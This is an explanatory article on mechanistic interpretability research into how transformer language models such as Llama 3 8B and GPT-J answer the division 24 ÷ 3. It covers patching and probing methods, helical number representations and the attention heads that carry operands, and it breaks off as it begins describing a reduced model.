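# How language models answer a simple division: memorised facts, attention heads and parallel computation

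## The question, the parts of a transformer and the ways of testing them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads text in units called tokens and writes one token at a time. Any ability it has with numbers comes from training, mostly on ordinary text, rather than from programmed rules of arithmetic. Even so, many models complete the prompt "24 / 3 =" with "8" without writing any working first.

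How language models answer a simple division such as 24 ÷ 3 is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model as well as its outputs. According to one account, the model recalls a memorised fact while several attention heads (components described below) work in parallel. This sounds plausible, since most people know 24 ÷ 3 by heart too, but a correct answer is very weak evidence for it, because a lookup, a division procedure and a lucky mix of rules of thumb would all produce the same digit. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the model, which requires its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models (GPT-J from 2021, Pythia and the first Llama from 2023, and Llama 3 from 2024). Applying these results to the much larger systems of 2026 requires an extra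 assumption.

### One forward pass

All of these models are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so the prompt (ignoring spaces) becomes the four tokens "24", "/", "3" and "=". Some other models split 24 into "2" and "4".

The model first looks up a vector, a list of some four thousand numbers, for each token. The four vectors then go through 32 layers, one after another. A run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one next token. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, write its update at one position as

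x(l) = x(l−1) + A(l) + F(l)

Here x(l−1) is the vector as it arrives from the layer below, A(l) is the combined output of the attention heads in layer l, and F(l) is the output of that layer's feed-forward part. The feed-forward part takes x(l−1) + A(l) as its input, so it works on whatever attention has just brought in. The result, x(l), goes up to the next layer. (The formula leaves out some constant terms and a rescaling step.)

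Each component adds its output to the stream without replacing what is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the formula to show that the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus every output added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed. But the contributions are not independent, because later components compute theirs from a stream that earlier ones have changed.

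An attention head moves information between positions. At "=", the head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position it can read. It turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, uses the weights to average the positions' value vectors, and adds a transformed version of this average to the stream at "=". A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on "24" mostly delivers a transformed copy of the stream's contents at that position. In models of this type, a position can read only itself and the positions before it. So "24" receives no information from "3", and the model can first combine information about the two numbers at "3" or at "=".

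The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, transforms each position's vector separately, so it cannot take in the 24 from another position. In Llama-7B, the model that Yu and Ananiadou studied, each feed-forward layer consists of 11,008 neurons. Every neuron has an input pattern and an output vector. The better the incoming vector matches the pattern, the more of the output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

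After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at "=", the answer position, to predict the answer. It compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and each comparison gives a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If "8" gets a logit of 12, "6" gets 10 and "7" gets 9, and we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. A model that always picks the most likely token would then output "8".

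### Four claims and two rivals

The account bundles together four claims, any of which could fail while the others stand:

- The model stores the answer as a memorised fact, a link from this particular problem to 8.
- Attention heads retrieve that fact.
- The work runs in parallel, in several components at once.
- The model writes no intermediate step.

The output alone settles only the claim about writing. If "8" is the first token after "=", the model wrote no intermediate steps, but its 32 layers run in sequence and could compute many intermediate results that never become text. The claim about parallel work is partly true of any transformer, because the heads within a layer operate side by side by design. Whether separate components do separate parts of the division remains open. Storage and retrieval may also happen in different components. The feed-forward layers could store a fact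 while the heads only carry the two numbers to where the lookup happens. That would fit the usual roles as Barez and colleagues describe them, with attention mainly routing information and feed-forward layers often supplying facts.

One rival to the account is that the model uses a general division algorithm, a procedure that, like long division, works for any numbers. The closest candidate so far performs addition. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works within a single forward pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues for a similar structure, in which separate groups of neurons each produce one digit of the result. The quotient in this problem, 8, has only one digit, so there would be little work to split between such groups.

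The other rival explanation is that the model combines partial rules, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. For example, one neuron might respond when the first number is between 21 and 29 and the second is 3, and raise the scores of 7, 8 and 9. Another might respond when an even number is divided by an odd one and raise the scores of even answers, which is right whenever the division is exact. Neither neuron stores the fact that 24 ÷ 3 is 8, but their combined effect raises the score of 8 more than that of any other number.

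These possibilities overlap. A child doing long division relies on a memorised times table at every step, and Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics as memorised rules. The dispute is largely about whether the model has memorised single problems or patterns that many problems share. If a model used only one of the three mechanisms, the predictions would differ. Erasing the stored answer to 24 ÷ 3 should leave 27 ÷ 3 intact. Removing a partial rule should make the model somewhat worse at all the problems that fit its pattern, while damaging a general algorithm should cause errors almost everywhere. A real network may well mix all three. The problem 24 ÷ 3 is also a poor one for detecting an algorithm, since it probably appears many times in any model's training data.

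### Removing and swapping components

The oldest test is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and see what the model can no longer do. They either set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a component.

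Ablation can show that a model relies on a head without showing what the head does. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-7B in turn and found that losing one particular head cut accuracy on two-digit division from 51.4 to 13.8 percent. Because the damage was of a similar order with one-digit and three-digit numbers, they inferred that such heads store the one-digit facts on which longer problems depend. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show that this head stores facts, because removing a head that only carried the divisor to the answer position would cause the same kind of damage at every number length.

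Conversely, an important head can look dispensable, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another prompt. It goes like this:

1. Run the model on "24 / 3 =" and save the output of, say, one attention head at the answer position.
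2. Run it on "12 / 2 =", to which the answer is 6, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
3. See which answer gains.

If 12 becomes more likely, the head was carrying the dividend, since 24 ÷ 2 is 12. If 4 does, it was carrying the divisor, since 12 ÷ 3 is 4. If 8 does, the head delivered something close to the finished answer, as it should if heads retrieve the fact. The patched model's output usually falls between those of the two original runs, so researchers measure shifts in logits or probabilities. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, average the relative rise of the new answer and the relative fall of the old one.

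What the test can find depends on the choice of prompts and the direction of the swap. Both prompts here are divisions, so the swap will miss a component that only registers the operator. Comparing "24 / 3 =" with "24 - 3 =" would pick it up. To see why direction matters, suppose one head brings the dividend to "=" and another brings the divisor. Patching either one alone from "24 / 3 =" into "12 / 2 =" never produces 8, so a search for components that are *sufficient* for 8 would miss both. Patching either one from "12 / 2 =" into "24 / 3 =" destroys the 8, which shows that both heads are *necessary*. If two heads are redundant, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect.

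*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion weights, found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could change the interpretation of the results. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

### Reading values from vectors

Two further tests leave the computation alone and try to read what a vector contains.

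A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a value from the model's vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and each of the four token positions, with 1,000 possible answers. They fitted the probes on 80 percent of the prompts that the model answered correctly, and tested them on the rest. If the probes at "=" fail in the lower layers and succeed in the upper ones, the answer becomes readable somewhere in between.

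A probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. In arithmetic, the probe may also compute the answer itself. A vector that holds both 24 and 3 contains everything needed to work out 8, so a sufficiently flexible probe could do the division even if the model had not. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can compute much less on their own. Another safeguard is a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Belinkov calls the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A probe that scores 90 percent on the real answers and 85 percent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high score is mostly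 evidence that it can memorise.

Researchers can also erase the direction that the probe relies on from the vector. If the model then gets the division wrong, it was using information along that direction. If it still prints 8, the test doesn't settle whether the model uses that information, because the same information may be present elsewhere in another form.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer, which produces a ranking of tokens. Comparing the rankings from successive layers shows how "8" rises from a low rank to the top. Researchers also apply the lens to the output vector of a single neuron to see which answers that neuron makes more likely.

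But the lens relies on middle layers encoding information in the same format as the last one. When "8" is missing at layer 12, the model may not have computed it yet, or it may hold it in a form that the final step cannot decode. A variant called the tuned lens learns a translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see. Like the probe, both versions show what information someone can recover from a vector, but researchers need an intervention to establish whether the model uses it.

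### How much a circuit accounts for

Once researchers have found the components that matter, they treat them as a circuit, a subset of the model that should account for most of its behaviour on one task. To check this they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues define this faithfulness as

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(empty)) / (NL(model) − NL(empty))

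NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(model) is always 1, because the prompts are limited to those the full model answers correctly. NL(empty) is the value after replacing every component's output with its average over all arithmetic prompts. It need not be zero, since an averaged model can still give numbers higher logits than words.

Suppose the empty model gives "8" a logit of 4 and its top token a logit of 10, so NL(empty) is 0.4. With only the circuit intact, "8" gets 18 and the top token, "6", gets 20, so NL(circuit) is 0.9. Then F = (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which is a high score even though the circuit's top answer is 6 rather than 8. Faithfulness measures how close the correct answer's logit comes to the top logit, not the share of problems the circuit gets right. It also depends on the baseline of the logits. Adding 10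 to all of them lowers F to about 0.78 but leaves every probability the same.

A high value means that the circuit is roughly sufficient. It does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible, since the whole model scores a perfect 1, or how the circuit's components arrive at the answer. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses a version of the measure that compares circuits across tasks.

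The prompts behind a score also need checking. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their circuits describe how it succeeds, and its errors need separate analysis. They also use integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11, with both numbers between 0 and 300. In about half of all such pairs, the divisor is larger than the dividend and the answer is 0, which is a rather different problem from 24 ÷ 3.

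## How the numbers and their roles are represented

### One token or several

To divide 24 by 3, a model first needs vectors for the two numbers, and these depend on its tokeniser, the fixed program that cuts text into tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) lists which whole numbers have their own token: 0 to 361 in GPT-J, 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama, whose heads Yu and Ananiadou ablated, splits numbers into digits. Some newer open models still do this, including Google's Gemma 2 9B from 2024.

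A model that splits numbers into digits receives the prompt as "2", "4", "/", "3", "=". At "2", it has no access to later tokens, so it can't distinguish 2 from 24 or 240. It has to assemble 24 at "4" or later, using an attention head to bring in the 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs extra steps to collate its digits. It also generates its answer one digit at a time, so it has to choose the leading digit before it produces the rest. For example, "8" is the whole answer to 24 ÷ 3, but it is also the first token of 80, the answer to 240 ÷ 3.

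One advantage of single-digit tokens is that the methods taught in school work on them. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that pack several digits into a token, and they accept that their analysis might come out differently on models with single-digit tokens. The reverse caution applies to Yu and Ananiadou's suggestion that longer problems depend on one-digit facts, which is a more natural idea for the original Llama, with its single-digit tokens, than for Llama 3.

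When a tokeniser treats "24" as a single token, the index it assigns is arbitrary and doesn't show that 24 is even or close to 25. The model has to learn these properties in training and store them in the token's vector or in its own early layers.

### What the first feed-forward layer adds

In Llama3-8B, part of this information comes from the first feed-forward layer. Nikankin and colleagues ran the number tokens from 0 to 300 through the model and recorded the activity of the neurons in this layer that matter most for arithmetic. One neuron is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 8, 18 and 28. The arithmetic circuit stayed highly faithful with about 1 percent of the layer's neurons.

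At this depth, no important attention head has moved information between the numbers yet, so these neurons add the same features to "24" whether the model is going to divide it or subtract from it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore treat the layer as an extension of the initial lookup. For 24, the neurons that respond to numbers above 100 and to numbers ending in 8 should stay inactive, which narrows down what the number can be.

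The neuron for 17 and 170 seems to pick up something about how people write numbers, even though the model receives each of these numbers as a single token, not as separate digits. Both numbers begin with the same two digits. The neuron would be a strange measure of size, since about 150 other numbers lie between them.

### A line and four circles

Looking at one neuron at a time gives a piecemeal picture, so Kantamneni and Tegmark searched for a pattern in the whole vector. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves, to the vectors that came out of the first layer. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Between 0 and 99, the direction in which the vectors varied most also followed the size of the number in nearly a straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the vector of a number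 a:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine entries, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that converts them into a full-length vector. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a point on a circle. As a increases, the point moves around the circle and returns to its start after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, depending on the circle's period. One circle combined with the linear term a traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

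For 24 and 3 the entries work out as follows, with the angles of their sum and their quotient added for comparison:

| Entry | 24 | 3 | Sum, 27 | Quotient, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 24 | 3 | 27 | 8 |
| Period 2 | 0° (cos 1, sin 0) | 180° (cos −1, sin 0) | 180° | 0° |
| Period 5 | 288° (cos 0.31, sin −0.95) | 216° (cos −0.81, sin −0.59) | 144° | 216° |
| Period 10 | 144° (cos −0.81, sin 0.59) | 108° (cos −0.31, sin 0.95) | 252° | 288° |
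| Period 100 | 86.4° (cos 0.06, sin 1.00) | 10.8° (cos 0.98, sin 0.19) | 97.2° | 28.8° |

On the circle with period 10, 24 is at the same point as 4, 14 and 34, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The circle with period 100 has a different point for every two-digit number, but 24 and 25 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 180 degrees on the circle with period 2. Goodfire suspects that models also have the circles with shorter periods because the one with period 100 is too imprecise to separate neighbouring numbers.

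A test on GPT-J supports the same point about the linear term. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the model's number vectors and tried to add numbers along it. The line had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

In 2024 Levy and Geva argued that models encode numbers digit by digit, with circles in base 10, while Zhu and colleagues proposed that models encode them along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal evidence for both proposals as limited. A strict digit code would represent 24 as a 2 in the tens place and a 4 in the units place, so 24 and 27 would have the same tens value. On the circle with period 100, they have different positions, with 25 and 26 between them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted that circle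 without any number ending in 3 and then added those numbers back, each was roughly in its correct position. This favours a continuous circle, although a model could use digit codes as well.

The choice of periods is less certain than it looks in the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark picked 100 partly because people count in base 10, and the wave with period 2 disappeared from their analysis when they included one more number, 361. The evidence for the helix therefore comes mainly from interventions.

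### Division is a weaker case than addition

The interventions were a form of activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem such as 24 + 3, then on another that differed only in the first number. In the second run they replaced that number's vector with the helix fitted to 24, and measured how far the logit of 27 rose. For comparison they also patched in the entire original vector, a polynomial with nine terms, and the nine principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most). They repeated the test on other operations. The figures below are the rise in the right answer's logit at whichever layer gave the largest effect:

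| Task | Entire vector | Helix | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, remainder dropped | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The division results give little reason to think that the helix's circles matter for that task, because a polynomial, which has no circles, does exactly as well. Each recovers 83 percent of the entire vector's effect. For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent and the polynomial only 37 percent. A smooth measure of the dividend's size therefore explains the division result as well as the helix does, which is plausible for a task in which 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 all have the answer 4. The principal components do better than both, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model may use further structure for such tasks.

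The division test was also narrow. The researchers patched only the dividend, and the divisor was always 5, which is a special case for a code with periods of 5 and 10. The test therefore doesn't show how GPT-J represents a divisor that varies between problems, such as the 3 in 24 ÷ 3.

### Why adding angles does not divide

For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model uses the helix like a clock dial. Attention heads copy the two helices to "=", and feed-forward layers combine them into the helix of the sum. The table of angles shows why this works. A number a has the angle 360° × a/T on the circle with period T, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. On the circle with period 10, 144° + 108° = 252°, the position of 27. On the circle with period 5, the total is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is also the position of 27.

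The vectors hold cosines and sines rather than angles, so the model would need a rule such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

With the values for period 10 this gives (−0.81)(−0.31) − (0.59)(0.95) = −0.31, the cosine of 252°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models do something like this, but they could not isolate the step inside GPT-J. The model's mistakes are consistent with it, however. More than 70 percent of its wrong answers to addition problems are off by exactly ten, and such answers still have the right position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

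Subtracting the angles would give the difference, 21. To get the quotient, the model would have to divide the angle of 24 by the *number* 3, and the angle of 3 doesn't directly help with that. The circles also discard full turns. On the circle with period 10, 24 steps of 36° make 864°, which is two full turns plus 144°, so 24 sits at 144°. A third of 144° is 48°, which is not the position of any whole number.

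If the model tried every possible number of lost turns, it would get 48°, 168° and 288°. Only 288° is the position of a whole number, 8. So this circle does contain the last digit of the answer, provided the division is exact. But the method fails for 24 ÷ 4, where it gives both 1 and 6, because 4 and 24 share a position and 4 ÷ 4 is 1.

Dividends below 100 don't complete a full turn of the circle with period 100, so dividing the angle for 24 (86.4°) by 3 gives the angle for 8 (28.8°). But each divisor requires a different rescaling, and 7 and 9 are each only 3.6° from the answer. A slide rule avoids the rescaling by spacing numbers according to their logarithms, which turns division into subtraction (log 24 − log 3 = log 8), but the helix formula has no logarithmic term.

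A model might still be able to divide using these representations. It could learn which quotient goes with each pair of positions, and the linear term gives it a rough size to start from. But such a learned table would be much closer to memorised facts or partial rules than to a general algorithm.

### The shared addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

The most detailed account of a model computing with these circles, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), also concerns addition. It is the technical paper behind Goodfire's article on the addition module. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than working on a circle of twelve months as they had expected.

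To show this, they copied part of the vector at the last token of the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60 percent of such swaps between months and numbers, the model printed the sum that the months question implied, or that sum plus 100. It never printed a month. Swapping in the other direction also worked, turning 6 + 8 into February. In many cases where the model had named the wrong month, the swap showed that it had got the sum right but failed to convert it to the correct month.

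The addition happens in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues could change either input separately at the last token just before that layer's feed-forward part, but they could no longer do so cleanly just after it, when information about the result had appeared. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, whereas zeroing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

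This is strong evidence that the circles take part in a computation. It is incomplete because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answer by moving points around them. It is also hard to reconcile fully with the clock account, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of the sum explains the vector at "=" less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J. They suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

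For 24 ÷ 3, the module mainly illustrates what a similar discovery about division would look like. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition, and left out even questions such as which month comes four months *before* July. If the module processed 24 and 3 as it processes numbers in an addition, it would produce 27.

### Which number is being divided

Addition is also easier than division because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, whereas 24 ÷ 3 is 8 and 3 ÷ 24 is 0.125. If a model simply added the vectors for 24 and 3 at "=", both prompts would give the same total, so it needs some way to record which number is the dividend and which is the divisor. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

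The tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, is a classic way to represent which item is in which position. It uses a vector for each item, called a filler, and a vector for each position, called a role. Multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role gives a grid of numbers for each pair, and adding these grids represents the whole expression. Suppose that 24 has the filler (2, 1) and 3 has (1, 3), while the dividend's role is (1, 0) and the divisor's is (0, 1). Adding the fillers alone gives (3, 4) for both 24 ÷ 3 and 3 ÷ 24. With roles, 24 ÷ 3 becomes a grid with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and 3 ÷ 24 becomes one with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1).

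In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models develop something like this without being designed to. Their method, DISCOVER, fits filler and role vectors so that the sum of the filler-role pairs, after a linear transformation, is as close as possible to the model's own vectors. They then replace the model's vectors with these approximations and check whether it still answers correctly.

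They applied it to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on problems that combine one addition with one multiplication of whole numbers between −9 and 9. The model's accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points when it used the artificial vectors. The best fit came from assuming that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, together with their roles in the expression.

Because the parts are simply added together, researchers can edit one of them. In McCoy and colleagues' example, the prompt is −2 + 3 × −4, and the answer is −14. Subtracting the pair for 3 in its role and adding the pair for 8 in the same role should make the model behave as if the prompt had been −2 + 8 × −4, and answer −34. Edits of this type produced the intended answer 97.8 percent of the time, as did edits that swapped the positions of two numbers.

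The swaps come closest to addressing the question about division, but no problem in the experiment required GPT-OSS to tell a dividend from a divisor. Exchanging −2 and 3 in the example changes the answer to 11, so the model must distinguish the number that is added from the one that is multiplied. Exchanging 3 and −4 does not change the answer, because multiplication works in either order.

It is also somewhat uncertain whether, in arithmetic, the model combines numbers with roles or has a separate code for each pair, such as "3 as a factor". McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding certain pairs while fitting DISCOVER and then testing it on them. DISCOVER did well on the withheld pairs in the other tasks they gave GPT-OSS, which involved logic, computer code and English grammar, but not in arithmetic. Noise may be the cause, but separate codes are also possible, since the model would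 need them for only 19 numbers in a few positions.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at a number's own token, leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. Changing the number still worked almost as well as before, but changing its role worked much less well. This indicates that the model stores a number's identity mostly at its own token and spreads its role over several tokens.

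In "24 / 3 =", the token "24" comes before the "/", so its vector is the same as in "24 + 3 =". The "/" is the first position where the model can record that 24 is the dividend, after an attention head has copied information about 24 there.

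## What the attention heads do

Once the early layers have processed "24 / 3 =", the vectors at "24" and "3" hold detailed information about each number. Only attention heads can bring that information to "=", where the model predicts the answer. Some researchers think the heads only carry the dividend, the divisor and the operator to "=", where other components work out the 8, while others think some heads also store division facts in their weights. Attention heads can be said to *retrieve* a memorised fact only if the second view is at least partly right.

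### One head, from "3" to "="

An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which stay the same whatever the prompt. At "=" it calculates:

score(j) = (W_Q x(=)) · (W_K x(j)) / √d

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σ exp(score(k))

output = W_O · Σ weight(j) · W_V x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and the sums run over every position through "=". W_Q produces the query at "=", while W_K and W_V produce each position's key and value. The score is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Each of these two vectors has d entries (128 in Llama 3 8B), and dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a head can pick out a token by its place in the prompt as well as by its content.

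Nikankin and colleagues found that head 13 in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, or L15H13 for short, reads the divisor (researchers count layers and heads from zero). The model puts a start-of-text token before the prompt, so the head has five positions to read from. As a made-up example, suppose its scores are 4 for "3", 1 for the start token and 0 for "24", "/" and "=". The weights are then about 0.91 for "3", 0.05 for the start token and 0.02 for each of the others. The head therefore adds mostly 0.91 times W_O W_V x(3) to the stream at "=".

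The formula also limits what a single head could store. Suppose that a head reads from both numbers, with weights that don't depend on which numbers they are. Its direct effect on the logit of 8 is then a sum p(24) + q(3), where p depends only on the dividend and q only on the divisor. The same holds for any other pair of numbers, so

[p(24) + q(3)] + [p(32) + q(4)] = [p(24) + q(4)] + [p(32) + q(3)]

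Both 24 ÷ 3 and 32 ÷ 4 equal 8, while 24 ÷ 4 is 6 and 32 ÷ 3 isn't a whole number. If the head raises the score of 8 for the first two problems, it raises that score by the same amount, on average, for the other two. Looking up the answer for the *pair* 24 and 3 therefore takes another mechanism. The attention weights could change with the numbers, the vector at "3" could already carry information about the 24, or a feed-forward layer could combine the heads' outputs.

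### Operands and results in GPT-J and Llama 2

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were among the first to trace this route. They worked mainly with GPT-J and patched whole attention modules (all the heads in one layer) and feed-forward layers. Their 1,200 pairs of questions covered all four operations. At the last token, the effects were largest in layers 11 to 18 for attention and around layer 20 for the feed-forward layers.

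This order suggests that attention brings in the numbers and the feed-forward layers then calculate, but attention could also be delivering finished answers. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A division version of the test would save the attention output of one layer on "32 / 4 =" and insert it into the run on "24 / 3 =". If that output encodes the finished answer, 8, the swap should change very little. If it carries the dividend, the vector at "=" now combines 32 with 3, and 8 becomes less likely.

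When both answers are the same number, their measure (the one that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted) simplifies to

effect = ½ (x + 1/x) − 1

where x is the answer's probability after the swap divided by its probability before. The effect is 0 if nothing changes and positive if the probability moves in either direction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, makes x equal to 0.25 and the effect about 1.1.

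When the answers differed, the upper half of GPT-J's feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for 40.2 percent of the total effect of all feed-forward layers. When the answers matched, that share fell to 4.4 percent, so the contribution of these upper layers depended mostly on the result. The effects of attention had much the same profile across the layers in both tests, with a peak at layer 13, as one would expect if attention carries operands.

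Because Stolfo and colleagues treated all the heads of a layer as one unit, their test could miss a single head that delivers results among others that carry operands. A layer that brought in both operands at once could also be misidentified as delivering the result, because the swap would turn 24 ÷ 3 into 32 ÷ 4 and leave the answer unchanged.

They also compared arithmetic with factual prompts, such as naming the country whose capital is Paris. In the factual prompts, the largest feed-forward effects came early, at the token for the subject ("Paris"), and the upper feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for only 4.2 percent. If GPT-J answered 24 ÷ 3 in the same way, it would look up the 8 at an earlier token, and a head would carry the answer to "=". The arithmetic results don't fit that pattern, but GPT-J could still look up the answer at "=" itself. That would make sense, since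 neither number alone determines the answer.

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B. They compared sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which the word "nothing" replaced "plus". They patched one head at a time and counted it as important if the logit of the right answer fell by more than 5 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the heads met this threshold, most of them in layers 12 to 17. Some of these, such as head 22 in layer 12, attend mainly to the numbers, and others, such as head 2 in layer 14, to the operator.

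High attention to a number doesn't show what information the head passes on. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the vectors entering each feed-forward layer at the last token with the model's output vectors for the number tokens. Between layers 12 and 17, the input became sharply more similar to the vectors for the two operands. The feed-forward layers started to push the residual stream towards the correct answer only from layer 17. The operands therefore reach the last token before the answer appears there, although similarity is a correlational measure and can miss information in another format.

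### Six heads for division in Llama 3 8B

The most detailed list of division heads comes from Nikankin and colleagues. They patched every head in Llama 3 8B and then looked for the smallest set that kept the circuit's faithfulness high. Six of the model's 1,024 heads were enough for division:

| Head | Reads from | Other operations whose circuits include it |
|---|---|---|
| L2H2 | Operator | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
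| L5H31 | Not specified | Addition |
| L15H13 | Divisor | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
| L15H14 | Not specified | Multiplication |
| L16H21 | Dividend | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
| L18H16 | Not specified | Multiplication |

With these heads, the division circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96. Addition and subtraction also need six heads each, but multiplication needs 20 to reach 0.90. The division score shows that the other 1,018 heads can be fixed at their average output with little loss of faithfulness. It doesn't measure the six heads' share of the computation, because the circuit also includes every feed-forward layer. The score is also raised by the many prompts with the answer 0, which a model can often get right from a rough estimate of the two numbers.

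Each of the six heads is also used in at least one other operation, whereas a head dedicated to storing division facts should appear only in the division circuit. Overlap with multiplication is weaker evidence against this kind of storage, because 24 ÷ 3 = 8 and 3 × 8 = 24 express the same fact, and a head that stored it could serve both operations. But L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 are also used in addition and subtraction, which is much easier to explain if they carry the parts of the problem rather than division facts.

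A head that reads from "3" could still deliver more than the divisor. A head in any of the fifteen layers before L15H13 could have copied the 24 into the vector at "3". L15H13 would then be reading a vector that contains the whole problem, perhaps even its answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for L15H13, L2H2 and L16H21 by setting to zero all earlier attention that moves information to the position each head reads from. The circuit performed no worse, and they concluded that each head delivers information only about the token it reads from.

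The test is close to trivial for L16H21, because only the start token precedes the dividend, and not very informative for L2H2, which has only two layers before it. The result for L15H13 is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that the model combines 24 and 3 at the divisor's position and then sends the result to "=". However, Nikankin and colleagues give no figures for this ablation, and they ran it only on the three heads that all four operations share, so L5H31, L15H14 and L18H16 could in principle do something else.

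The result also suggests how Llama 3 8B could distinguish 24 ÷ 3 from 3 ÷ 24 without recording at "/" which number comes first. L16H21 always reads the number before the operator and L15H13 the number after it, and each head has its own W_V and W_O. The 24 therefore reaches "=" in one format when it is the dividend and in another when it is the divisor, so the model would not need a separate role vector. This is an inference from which number each head reads, and GPT-OSS may work differently, since McCoy and colleagues found that it spreads a number's role over several tokens.

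### When the numbers reach "="

The layer numbers in the table suggest that the operands travel late, in layers 15 and 16. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this timing directly by stripping Llama 3 8B of as much communication between tokens as it could lose. Applied to "24 / 3 =", their reduced model works as follows:

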